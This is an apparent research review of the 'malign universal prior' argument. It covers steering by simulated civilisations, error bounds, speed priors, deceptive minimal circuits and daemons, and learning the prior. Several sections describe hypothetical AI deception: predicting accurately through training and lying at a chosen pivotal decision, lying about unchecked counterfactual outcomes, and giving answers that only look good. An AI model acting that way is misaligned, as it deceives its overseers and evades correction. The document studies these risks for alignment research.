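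Christiano's main reply was that the first three rows add up the complexity of one program when a simpler one is available. A program could search many universes for a conspicuous pattern, such as the sequence that occurs most often or the events with the highest energy, and print what it finds. He thought it extremely likely that some search of this kind is simpler than a search for important decisions, because the agents can adapt to whichever search is easiest to write down. The honest program can't substitute an easier search, because it has to define what counts as an important decision.

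Cohen agreed that this would save many bits compared with the first three rows, but pointed out that the program would also need to interpret a physical pattern as bits and choose which pattern to use if several civilisations leave messages. He tentatively guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the search for messages is 15 bits shorter, it takes 15 bits instead of 30. Adding 20 bits for the agents' two decisions gives 35, so the honest program's lead falls from 66 bits to 5.

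Twenty bits also means that only about one civilisation in a million decides to steer. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the steering hypothesis would be five bits ahead instead of five behind, and its share of the prediction would rise from 3 per cent to 97 per cent. Neither man had evidence that could distinguish between the two figures.

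There may also be a limit to the steering hypothesis's advantage. Wyeth argues that pointing to a predictor on an inhabited planet can't take many more bits than describing the agents' universe, because laws that fill a universe with intelligent life make intelligence easy to define. An honest program could in principle contain those same laws, run them to find out what intelligent life looks like, and use the result to search our universe for a decision-maker. It would need extra instructions for the comparison, but it wouldn't depend on anyone guessing a channel or taking an interest in us. If this works, the steering hypothesis can be ahead by only about the length of those extra instructions.

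### Simulated copies of our own universe

Wei Dai, whose argument Wyeth quotes, made the comparison closer by supposing that the agents' universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions. Write K(a|b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b to work with. If P is the laws of physics, the two lengths are

real planet: K(P) + K(our starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the planet | the rest)

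simulated planet: K(P) + K(their starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | the rest)

The laws contribute the same number of bits to both hypotheses. The starting conditions may be about equally simple, and the simulators' civilisation develops from theirs without further description. Dai imagines that they build a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. A program that points to one of these reconstructions should be about as long as one that points to the real planet, and there are a trillion programs that point to reconstructions. Dai concludes that the simulations would have far more weight than the original, as long as civilisations like ours are fairly likely to go on to run them.

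A trillion copies give the simulators more weight, but not a trillion times more. Picking out one copy takes about 40 more bits than picking out the whole group, so each copy has about a trillionth of the group's weight. All the pointers into a universe combined can't have more weight than the universe itself. The copies help because they make up a larger share of the places a short pointer might land, which could be a real advantage if our planet is hard to find in its own universe.

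The simulators also have to choose when to interfere. If they divide a trillion copies evenly among a million possible moments, only a million copies depart from the truth at each moment. The simulations might then have nearly all the weight but give the false outcome at that moment a probability of only about one in a million. Dai's argument therefore works only if the simulators run many copies and agree on which moments matter.

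### Conditions on the two universes

Wyeth, who had been sceptical, came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. He still lists a good many demands on the simulating universe:

- Its laws have to be simple, and they have to produce intelligent life by evolution. If the program had to define intelligence explicitly, it would be simpler to use that definition to point at the predictor in our universe.
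- Life probably has to appear fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits this to Abram Demski, another researcher.
- The inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes that they can never reach physically, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilisations that are trying the same thing. This may be hard, because no computable universe contains a device that gives exact values of the universal prior, which they might need in order to reason about one another.

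The predicting universe must be computable and preferably simple, because the simulators would have to run many more simulations to include a complex one. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about the simulators, which they can presumably do only roughly.

Each demand that a civilisation might fail to meet adds to B. With four independent demands, each met with a probability of one in ten, B would be about 13 bits. The timing condition is less clearly a problem for the agents. Xu allowed only two bytes for the entire channel by using enormous numbers with short definitions. Agents can wait for a time given by one of those numbers if they live long enough and their universe is still habitable then, whereas a camera on Earth operates at a date that nobody chose for its simplicity. Cohen's 18 bits for an output that hasn't started too early may be a fairer allowance.

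Wyeth thinks that even if both universes meet every demand, the simulators don't drastically outweigh the alternatives. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Xu's post, thinks steering hypotheses have an astronomical advantage because they explain so much about why the predictor receives one particular stream of data, but she gives no estimate in bits. Most of their disagreement is about A.

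### Rivals and costs

Even if rival civilisations with opposite aims cancelled each other out, this wouldn't restore the honest prediction. Suppose the honest hypothesis predicts a 0, and the steering hypotheses together have 32 times its weight, split equally between 0 and 1. The weighted average then gives 1 a probability of 16/33, or 48 per cent. Nobody has succeeded in steering, but the predictor is almost useless for that bit. Cancellation protects us only if the agents foresee it and therefore don't try to influence the prior.

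Christiano thought that most civilisations would try to influence the prior. If few try, each can gain a lot by trying. If the gains are small because many already try, the agents already control the prior. He expected the number of manipulators to settle at a level where they hold a large majority of the weight. This assumes that influence takes few resources for at least some of them. Xu considers another reason everyone might abstain, which is that people in every universe conclude that the prior is malign and stop using it, leaving nothing to influence. But a single universe with huge computers and people who still trusted the prior would be a target again.

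The computation needed for simulation matters most when good predictions depend on exact history. A camera pointed at a street records passers-by whose movements depend on what happened to them that morning. An honest program that contains our universe's real history gets these details right. Agents who simulate only a typical city have to guess, and each bit of log loss from guessing counts against them as much as an extra bit of program length. If their shortcuts add 200 bits of log loss, they need an anthropic update 200 bits larger.

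Christiano called this the hardest part of the agents' job and granted that it might make the universal prior benign once the prior is conditioned on real data. He added that the agents who matter are in the very largest universes, and that some of them may be able to reproduce our history exactly with plenty of computing power left over. The difficulty would also be little help to people who can't compute the prior and have to reason about what it contains, since they can't check whether a simulated history is exact either.

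### Changing the machine

All of these lengths depend on the machine that defines them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the universal machine changes the standard performance bounds for prediction only by a constant. They found no such guarantee for AIXI, which also acts, and an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically. Even for prediction, a constant can be large compared with the margins in this dispute. The shortest and longest of the Game of Life programs that Xu cites differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which is 18 times the 40 bits that the agents save through Xu's factors for machine and importance. A different language would also change the length of the honest program by an unknown amount.

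The dependence on the machine also suggests a defence. Xu proposes using some very precise historical data to determine which universal machine the predictor uses. Agents who couldn't reproduce that history wouldn't know whether the machine favoured their universe, so they couldn't target only the predictors whose machines did. On Xu's figures, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by ignoring unsuitable machines. That would be enough to overcome a five-bit lead for the steering hypothesis, but not a thousand-bit lead. The defence also assumes that exact histories take a lot of computation to simulate in every universe that matters, and that civilisations favoured by different machines can't agree to share the work and the influence. Agents who already print our data correctly might know much of the history, so the data that select the machine would have to be hard to infer from anything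 the predictor has seen.

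## How many wrong predictions could they cause before losing their influence?

Even if the steering hypotheses outweigh the honest one, they lose weight whenever an observation contradicts them. A short theorem about weighted averages limits how many errors they can cause before they have no weight left.

### Deriving the bound

Take an honest program of 1,000 bits that prints the true data for ever. It is one of the programs counted in M(x), so M(x) never falls below 2^-1000, however long x becomes. The predictor's probability for each new bit is the ratio of M after the bit to M before it. If we multiply together the probabilities that it gave to all the bits that arrived, the intermediate terms cancel, and the product is at least M(x). The product therefore never falls below 2^-1000 either. Each time the truth gets a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, which can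 happen at most 1,000 times. (Rescaling to allow for programs that stall only raises the probabilities, so the limit still holds.)

Sterkenburg proves the general version, which also covers hypotheses that give probabilities instead of certainties. Let w be the starting weight of some hypothesis and let m(x) be the probability it gives to the whole string x. The average gives x a probability A(x), a sum that includes the term w × m(x), so A(x) is at least that large. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

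−log2 A(x) ≤ −log2 m(x) − log2 w

The left side is the average's total log loss, and −log2 m(x) is the hypothesis's total log loss. The average's loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log2 w bits. This bound holds for every finite string, whatever produced it. It also holds for a predictor that averages only a finite list of time-limited programs, as long as we compare it with programs on that list.

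We can restart the bound at any later moment by treating the predictor's current weights as its starting weights. If the steering hypotheses now outweigh the honest one by 20 bits, or about a million to one, the honest hypothesis has a weight of about 2^-20. The predictor can then lose only about 20 more bits, enough for about 20 errors that each give the truth a probability of one half.

To cause all 20, the agents would have to take turns. About half of the steering weight would back a false bit the first time and disappear, then half of what was left, and so on until only the honest hypothesis remained. If they all back the same false bit, the truth gets a probability of about one in a million, and they lose everything on one error. More confident errors use up the allowance faster:

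| Probability given to the truth | Cost of each error, in bits | Most errors with a 1,000-bit honest program | Most errors with a 20-bit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 301 | 6 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 150 | 3 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 | 50 | 1 |

The agents can't use the whole 1,000 bits, because ordinary learning uses most of them. In the worked example with the 995-bit steering program, the predictor had already lost about 995 bits while the first 10,000 observations ruled out other programs. It lost the remaining five on the false prediction. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a more extreme case, in which every observation is the same colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. If the image is random, the original bound is about 6.3 million bits, but after seeing it once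 the predictor has almost nothing left to learn.

Real instruments are noisy, so an honest hypothesis will usually give probabilities. Even a predictor using the true probabilities would make mistakes, and the bound limits only the loss beyond that predictor's. Hutter proves in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the universal predictor makes finitely many errors whenever a predictor using the true probabilities does. But noise can increase the number of errors the steering hypotheses can cause. If they happen to get ten bits right to which the honest hypothesis gave even odds, they gain ten bits of weight on it and can cause up to ten more errors. Chernov and colleagues show that after an untypical past like this, future losses can exceed the original bound. This is unlikely to happen by luck. If the honest probabilities are correct, the chance that a given rival ever gains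 ten bits on them is at most 1 in 1,024.

### Does enough data make the predictor safe?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reviewed *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and thought guarantees of this kind showed that its argument had overlooked something. In the limit of large data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any world that a computer could generate. Agents who want to keep their weight in that limit have to predict accurately, so they have no freedom to influence anything. It should therefore be enough to give the predictor plenty of data before asking it to output anything. He added that nobody can tell how much data is enough, because the constant in the guarantee is uncomputable.

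This would work against agents who lied at random moments, since some of the lies would occur during training. But the bound limits only the number of errors, and the agents can choose when to make them. If they predict every training observation correctly, they lose no influence, whether there are a million observations or a billion. In the example of the person who thinks for a year in a sealed room, the agents could predict everything accurately until somebody asked for the advice.

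Simpler predictors have better accuracy guarantees. The error in an estimate from repeated independent measurements typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so a statistician knows roughly how accurate the next estimate will be. Chernov and colleagues note that the universal prior covers so many kinds of sequence that nothing useful can be said about its accuracy at a particular moment.

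One reply to Wentworth was that malign agents need only recognise some important decisions on which people get no feedback. On this view, the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but thought feedback mattered mainly as information. If people know the right answer in every kind of situation that an agent could recognise, they can add examples to the training data and eliminate the lying agents beforehand.

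Wentworth's remedy requires more than knowing the right answers. People would also have to find or construct inputs on which the agents would lie, and the agents would have to mistake those inputs for real decisions. Otherwise the agents would not lie until the real decision. The remedy therefore works for decisions that people can rehearse convincingly, but a decision that affects the whole future would be very hard to rehearse.

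### Predictions that change the world

Wentworth also described an exception to his own argument. The guarantee applies to worlds that a computer could generate. The universal prior is uncomputable, so a world whose events depend on the prior's predictions may not be one of them. The inequality still holds there, as it does for every string, but there may be no program in the average that predicts the data well. In that case, the prior could do nearly as well as the best program and still predict badly.

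When predictions can affect outcomes, agents can also influence events without making a wrong prediction. Suppose a predictor announces that a solvent bank will fail, and the bank's customers withdraw their money. The bank fails, the prediction comes true, and agents who wanted the bank to fail keep all their weight. Wentworth concluded that malignness depends heavily on how people use the predictor, and he expected the problem to disappear once researchers had a good account of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

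Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make some progress on such an account in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. The paper meets this condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it. The reply to Wentworth had already suggested that replacing the universal prior with a reflective oracle would leave an identical problem. That seems correct for timing, because predictions that eventually converge can still be false at a moment the simulated agents choose.

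### A few errors or tens of thousands

In his comments on Arbital, Christiano distinguished a weak and a strong form of the problem. In the weak form, an AI makes a small number of errors because it believes it may be in a simulation, and people can limit the total damage by correcting them. In the strong form, the AI is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. He regarded the strong form as a failure of learning, since an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should have noticed the pattern.

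The bound supports him. If steering hypotheses have 99.999 per cent of the weight and the honest hypothesis has the rest, the predictor can make at most 16 more errors in which it gives the truth a probability of one half or less. Ten thousand such errors would be possible only if the honest hypothesis had a weight of about 2^-10,000 or less, or if the predictor treated each occasion as unrelated to the last, which a universal predictor doesn't do.

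But even the weak form isn't safe by default. Christiano pointed out that the same error can occur in every prediction system at once and persist until a person intervenes, so engineers would have to ensure that a small number of errors couldn't do serious damage. He called this a very hard constraint, but one that also arises for more ordinary reasons.

Delayed feedback causes a similar difficulty with a single predictor. Suppose it prints the sealed room's report, a million bits long, before anyone sees any of the true bits. The steering hypotheses can make the whole report false. When the real report arrives, its first unexpected bit eliminates them, with a loss of about 20 bits if that was their lead. This counts as one error under the bound, although people may have spent the year following a long, detailed plan.

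### Do the opportunities run out?

Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives a reason to expect the danger to fade. He supposes that the simulators intervene at pivotal moments, which are important to them and have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^30 descriptions are shorter than 30 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of a predictor's first 2^40 moments (about a trillion) can have one. As pivotal moments become rarer and nothing strange happens at them, the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this type.

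A lemma that Chernov and colleagues prove for another purpose makes this more precise. For any computable sequence, the programs that match it up to moment n and then give the wrong bit have a total weight of at most a constant times 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. Programs that first err at a late moment can therefore have much weight only if a short program can print the number of that moment.

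Unfortunately, the constant may be enormous, and a typical date gets only about one bit more complex each time the predictor's age doubles. Just 89 bits are enough to number every nanosecond since the Big Bang. Wyeth accepts that fear of the simulators might affect a predictor for many years, particularly around important decisions.

Wei Dai argued that the simulators' weight need not fall. After interfering with one simulation, they can stop it and use the hardware to run a copy in which they have not yet interfered. There would then always be plenty of simulations that fit the data so far. But the error bound applies however often they reuse the hardware. A lead of 20 bits allows at most about 1,380 occasions on which the predictor gives a probability of at least one per cent to interference that doesn't happen. Later simulations can keep some weight in reserve, but they can't make the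 predictor expect interference at every moment for ever.

These arguments do little to protect the first pivotal decision. The agents may need to influence only one such decision, and they have a strong reason to avoid causing wrong predictions before it, since those would reduce their influence.

### A real problem that may not matter

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, at first doubted that the universal prior was especially malign, because the complicated worlds that might be targets seemed to far outnumber the simple worlds whose inhabitants could influence them. After making some rough estimates, he changed his mind and concluded, with about 85 per cent confidence, that the prior is malign but that this is mostly a curiosity.

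By his estimates, the danger depends on how many people like you use the predictor. If everybody like you in the universe has consulted it, the agents need about as many bits to single you out as an honest description does, and your own use is probably safe. If you are the first person in your universe to find such a predictor, and you use it for a crucial decision, they need far fewer bits. Steiner thought the danger would be greater still if you had never heard the argument and would predictably trust the answer. So the few errors the bound allows could fall on the person with the most at stake.

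Steiner considered the problem minor because nobody has a universal predictor, and he thought practical approximations would ignore programs they couldn't run. An AI might instead try to work out what the agents want by abstract reasoning, but he thought this would be very hard without simulating them, since beings in a simple universe needn't have simple desires, as our own case shows. He allowed that there might be exceptions, such as a universe-destroying bomb wired to go off if the predictor printed a 1, where we might guess that the agents would make it print a 0. His argument relies on the limits of real computers, so it wouldn't reassure somebody who had a universal predictor.

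### Which uses does the bound protect?

The bound is most useful for a long series of small forecasts that people can check quickly. An electricity company that predicts demand an hour ahead can survive 20 bad forecasts, and each one reduces the agents' weight. But if the company plans a year's maintenance from 10,000 forecasts before checking any of them, all 10,000 could be wrong.

It gives no protection against false predictions that nobody checks. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that agents could lie about the results of actions that people were unlikely to choose. Suppose a town asks how long two designs for a bridge would last. The predictor correctly says that the first would last 40 years, but falsely says that the second would collapse within five, when it would actually last a century. The town builds the first bridge, and it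 lasts 40 years. Nobody observes how long the second would have lasted, so the lie adds nothing to the log loss, and the agents can do the same at every later choice.

The town could sometimes build the design that the predictor advised against. If it did so at random for one choice in a hundred, it would take a hundred choices on average to test such a lie. But people can't do this when the rejected option might be catastrophic, or when they face the choice only once. The bound gives no useful protection to someone who asks for the design of a powerful machine and can't undo the result of building it, even if the predictor would never make another mistake.

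## Does the argument apply to predictors that can be built?

The universal prior is uncomputable, so neither people nor the simulated agents can run it. In 2024 nostalgebraist based an objection on this. Christiano's agents search other universes for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions. If those people compute the prior itself, their universe is uncomputable, and no Turing machine can simulate it. If their universe is computable, they must be using some practical method that only resembles the prior. The agents can study that method, but they influence the universal prior, and nobody has shown that influencing the prior would also influence the method.

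nostalgebraist thought that it probably doesn't. People who need a prediction can't wait for every program to finish, so a practical method will favour programs that answer quickly. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, because it has to run a whole universe, irrelevant galaxies included, before it prints anything useful. That slowness costs nothing in the universal prior, but in a practical predictor it would leave the program with almost no weight. On this view, the agents can influence a predictor they don't understand, and they understand predictors they can't influence.

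### Simulating a simulation of yourself

The agents would also have trouble observing their own influence on the predictor. Their universe would contain a simulation of the users' universe, which contains the predictor, which runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents. Each layer also computes many other things, so the innermost copy of the agents runs far more slowly than the original. Suppose the copy advances one step for every million steps of the original, and the predictor reads a bit that the agents write at step n. The agents see this happen only after step 1,000,000 × n, too late to change what they wrote.

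The agents could try to work out later events by reasoning instead of simulating them. nostalgebraist accepted that this might be enough to find the output channel, since the predictor will probably reuse a channel it has used once. Deciding which bit to print would be much harder, because the agents would need to forecast another world's history over a very long period.

### How well must the agents understand the predictor?

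A defender of the argument replied that theorists often study an idealised case first and correct for the differences later. We could assume that competent agents approximate the prior well and treat their approximation as exact. nostalgebraist answered with a distinction from applied mathematics, which a simple equation can illustrate:

εx² + x − 1 = 0

If ε is zero, the only solution is x = 1. If ε is 0.001, there are two solutions, one at about 0.999 and the other at about −1,001. Making ε smaller moves the first solution closer to 1 and the second further away, and nothing in the case ε = 0 suggests that the second exists. Mathematicians call a problem a singular perturbation when a tiny extra term qualitatively changes its behaviour like this. nostalgebraist's example was the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, which is a tiny part of the surrounding air but crucial for predicting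 how the air and the wing affect each other.

The universal prior may be a similar case. If the agents had exact access to it, the prior inside their simulation would be the same as the one outside. With approximations, each predictor contains agents who reason about a rougher predictor, which contains agents who reason about a still rougher one, and so on. The outermost predictor's behavior depends on the whole series, and nobody in the discussion knew whether the series converges.

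The defender thought that rough approximations of the inner layers often do little harm. A chess program has to model what its opponent expects it to do, and what it predicts the opponent will expect, but it can play quite well while treating the deeper moves as random. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust and where the other experts are weak, without building a copy of the government. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same. The defender replied that the experts are then playing a game, which the best player can still win.

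These examples show that an agent can influence a process without being able to run it, but not that a practical predictor would give a slow universe any weight. The defender argued that not all methods of prediction favour speed, since physicists accept theories whose exact consequences take an impractically long time to compute. Another participant thought the scenario was confused because it doesn't specify how anyone gets access to an uncomputable prior, or what sort of approximation they use instead.

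The defender's other reply doesn't depend on slow universes. If a learner used its computation as efficiently as possible, none of its hypotheses could contain a better predictor. Real learners aren't that efficient, so a search for good predictors might find a program that contains a more efficient reasoner. The reasoner must have its own goals and a reason to predict well for now, but the program doesn't have to simulate a civilisation or a universe. Researchers called such a reasoner a daemon, meaning a goal-directed optimiser that arises inside another optimisation process.

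### A limit on running time

The simplest computable substitute for the universal prior is to run every program up to a certain length for a fixed number of steps and average the predictions of those that match the data. If the step limit is too low to simulate the evolution of a civilisation, the steering hypotheses in Christiano's original argument get zero weight. Such a limit also excludes honest programs that simulate our universe from its beginning, leaving programs that take shortcuts.

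Within the limit, however, a slow hypothesis is still not penalised. If somebody had a computer large enough to run civilisations to the point where they print data, the comparison between steering and honest hypotheses would again depend on program length, so the time limit protects only people whose computers are too small to do this. Vanessa Kosoy claims more broadly that any sufficiently powerful Cartesian predictor, one whose hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, is exposed to this kind of attack.

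Trying every program is also impossible in practice. The honest program in the earlier examples was 1,000 bits long, and there are 2^1000 strings of that length. A predictor that people can build has to search for good hypotheses more efficiently, and the search method will affect what it finds.

### Making slow programs pay

A speed prior reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time increases. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the original version in 2002. In *The New AI*, he bases it on the postulate that all the data that no method can compute within time t should have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

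S(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time therefore costs a program as much as one extra bit of length. They also show that Schmidhuber's version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to counting each bit of length twice. The table applies this to a steering program that is five bits shorter than its honest rival.

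| Prior | Weight of a program with L bits and t steps | How much slower the steering program can be before it loses its lead | Time to compute the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2^-L | no limit | not computable |
| Filan and colleagues | 2^-L / t | 32 times | doubly exponential |
| Schmidhuber | about 2^-2L / t | about 1,000 times | exponential |

Neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time in general, so both are still far from practical. But they show how much a penalty for slowness could reduce the weight of steering programs. Suppose an honest model of an instrument takes 10^12 steps to print the data, while a steering program, which first has to evolve a civilisation, takes 10^60. On the variant by Filan and colleagues, this difference puts the steering program at a disadvantage of about 159 bits, far more than the 40 bits its agents could save through the machine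 and importance factors in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

A speed prior gives much weaker protection if the only good honest program is also slow. If the honest program has to simulate our universe from the beginning, and the steering program takes a billion times longer, the steering program's extra penalty is only 30 bits.

It also makes the limit on errors slightly looser. An honest program of L bits that prints n bits of data in n² steps has a weight of 2^-L / n². By the same argument as for the universal prior, the true next bit can get a probability of one half or less at most L + 2 log2 n times. With a 1,000-bit program and a million bits of data, the limit is about 1,040 errors instead of 1,000.

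Some researchers have hoped to apply the same idea to machine learning by penalising models that take longer to compute their answers. A model that behaves well only during training has to spend more time than one that simply does the task, because it must check whether training is over. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a well-tuned penalty could largely prevent a learner from choosing an optimiser with a simple but misaligned goal. It distinguishes this danger from one that depends on the course of training, in which a model picks up a goal early and then acts to protect it.

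### Can the smallest circuit contain an optimiser?

Christiano blamed the trouble with the universal prior on "too much compute", and suspected that it would disappear if people selected only for efficiency. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) turned this into a question about Boolean circuits, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Each gate does one small piece of work, so the number of gates measures the computation.

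His intuition was that it couldn't. Suppose a circuit contains an optimiser that reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and just predict well, with no way of deciding to do otherwise.

This intuition is hard to prove. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and the reasoning about whether to predict well may be hard to separate from the useful calculations. Someone might even have scrambled the circuit cryptographically. No efficient procedure could then extract the smaller circuit from it, so a proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a way to find it.

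A commenter proposed a counterexample in which the circuit has to predict what Christiano will say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to some maximum. An accurate circuit simulates every step and uses a selector to pick out his answer at step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always gives his answer at the last step. If Christiano makes sure not to change his mind after step n on any question that might be used for training, the smaller circuit passes every test. On later questions, he can use the extra steps to change his answer to whatever he likes. Here the optimiser is the person the circuit is supposed to predict, and he gains influence because the circuit saves gates by simulating him for too long.

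*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a more general argument that the smallest circuit might be dangerous. It assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit runs a learning algorithm to find a good policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and then follows that policy. It also assumes that the algorithm finds a deceptive policy on at least one of these tasks. Hubinger combines the tasks into one large task that begins by choosing one of them at random. Average performance on the combined task equals average performance across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore produce deceptive behaviour.

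The argument works because the fastest way to find a policy may not produce a policy that is itself fast. If the learning algorithm inside the circuit prefers simple policies, all the worries about preferring simple programs apply again, however efficient the circuit is as a whole. The missing remedy, which Hubinger called "forwarding the guarantee", would be to get the learning algorithm to select for efficiency too.

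One commenter noted that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is or on the fact that the circuit runs a learning algorithm. It shows that a dangerous circuit for a set of tasks implies a dangerous circuit for one task, and the converse is trivial. The argument is therefore only as strong as its assumptions. Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning when they can't write down a good policy, but the smallest circuit could have the policy built in and so wouldn't need gates for learning.

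Hubinger replied that built-in answers require too many gates when there are enough different problems. For instance, if each answer took 10,000 gates and a learning algorithm took a billion, the answers would need more gates than the algorithm after 100,000 problems. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where following the slope downhill should take fewer gates than storing an answer for every function. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would be too large, but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat a general learning algorithm. That doubt seems fair for any particular task, and neither had a proof.

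### Would an efficient agent be immune?

The year before Christiano posed his question, another alignment researcher, Jessica Taylor, considered a related one in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017). Taylor imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens may supply a rocket that works but also serves their own goals. Taylor wondered why an ideal agent would ever learn more about rockets by thinking about aliens who think about rockets.

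Her toy model represents a rocket design as a string of bits. The rocket works only if the string's hash, a random-looking sequence of bits computed from it, starts with 100 zeros. Finding such a string by trial and error would take about 2^100 attempts, but anyone can check one quickly. The civilisation knows one safe string and one treacherous string that both work, and it sends the treacherous one. The agent checks that the design works and accepts it, because it prefers a treacherous rocket to one that fails.

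The civilisation has power here only because it knows something the agent doesn't. But the agent is running the simulation, so it has performed every calculation the civilisation has. If the agent could learn from those calculations directly, it would know both strings and choose the safe one. Taylor concluded that an ideal agent might be able to avoid the problem, unless simulating beings with other goals were the most efficient way to discover some fact and the agent couldn't extract that fact from the simulation. A commenter suspected that extracting it could take an unreasonable amount of time.

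Taylor soon qualified her conclusion. In *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* (2017), she argues that even the most efficient agents will probably contain daemons and use some of their resources to control them. An agent with a large goal may divide it among subagents, which divide their own goals further, and a goal can become corrupted at any level. But a daemon that takes over must also protect itself from daemons. Taylor compares this to cancer in whales. A tumour can kill a whale, but it can't live as a whale does, because it would have to find food and resist tumours of its own. Any creature that lives like a whale needs defences against cancer, so having them doesn't put whales at a disadvantage to other such creatures.

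Defence could still require a lot of resources. If each of ten nested levels needs 10 per cent more than the level below, the total requirement rises by a factor of about 2.6, and more levels would raise it further. One commenter accepted that this could rule out a proof that safe agents are as efficient as unsafe ones, but thought it unlikely to be an unrecoverable problem in practice. Another doubted that well-built minds produce sophisticated daemons, since the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

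Taylor's posts complicate the defender's claim that a perfectly efficient learner would be safe. There might be no daemon that could defeat such a learner, but it would have to keep using computation to defend itself, and engineers who removed the defences to save that computation might not realise what they were for.

### The prior implicit in a neural network

Training a neural network adjusts the numbers in a network of fixed size instead of searching through programs of different lengths. Each prediction takes about the same amount of computation whatever those numbers are. Some critics therefore conclude that arguments about the universal prior, speed priors and smallest circuits are irrelevant to deep learning. But a network's design and training method make it more likely to learn some rules than others before it has seen any data. In 2020 Christiano called this tendency the network's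 prior and argued that it is the wrong one, which he considered a safety problem as well as a source of inefficiency.

He starts from the bound on log loss. With enough data, a universal prior predicts almost as well as any computable one, but it may lose many more bits along the way. A learner with a poor prior may therefore do better by finding a program that acts as a better prior and letting that program learn about the world. An intelligent reasoner would make a good prior because, before seeing any data, it can rule out many hypotheses, such as those under which its decisions would make no difference.

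Christiano saw two dangers in this. A reasoner that tries to make good predictions may learn to give answers that look good to people, which is often simpler than giving true answers to questions people can't check. Or it may have an unrelated goal and predict well only because that serves the goal, so it may stop predicting well when nobody can check its predictions. He thought both problems were serious in theory but was unsure how much they would matter in practice.

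His preferred remedy was to give the learner a better prior, so that a reasoner inside it would have no advantage. This resembles Cohen's honest program, which made the same bets on important decisions as the simulated agents did. Christiano proposed to learn the prior from human judgement. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the scheme as a search for a background model z, a body of information that people can read and use. It might be a few pages of assumptions and forecasting rules. Given past questions x1, x2, … with known answers y1, y2, …, the search looks for the z with the highest score:

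score(z) = log2 P(z) + log2 P(y1 | x1, z) + log2 P(y2 | x2, z) + …

P(z) is how plausible people find z before they see the data, and P(y1 | x1, z) is the probability they would give the first answer if they assumed z was true. Neural networks can learn to imitate these judgements, so people don't have to make every one themselves.

Beth Barnes, another researcher, illustrated the idea with dog breeds. Suppose the known examples are photographs taken in winter, the new ones were taken in summer, and all the huskies in the winter photographs are standing on snow. A network may learn that snow means husky. The search for z compares this rule with a description of the dogs' ears and coats. If the snow rule loses 95 bits on the winter photographs and the description loses 100, the snow rule fits them better. If people's judgements of plausibility then add 30 bits to the snow rule's total and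 only 10 to the description's, the search selects the description, because its total is 110 bits and the snow rule's is 125.

People then use the description to label a random sample of the summer photographs, and a final network learns to imitate their labels. It labels the remaining photographs, which are of the same kind as its training examples. The method relies on human judgement, rather than a network alone, to generalize from winter to summer.

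The main difficulty is the size of z. A few pages of notes won't match everything a large network can learn from data, so z may need to be more like a library. People would consult it through another model that summarises it or debates its contents. They might need only a small part of the library for each prediction, but they would have to judge how plausible all of it is. About a year after his proposal, Christiano thought that z would have to reflect the structure of the network that training would have produced anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the idea, thought in 2022 that z would probably be a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People would then need a way to understand the weights before judging them. Barnes said that none of the researchers had a version in mind that seemed likely to work.

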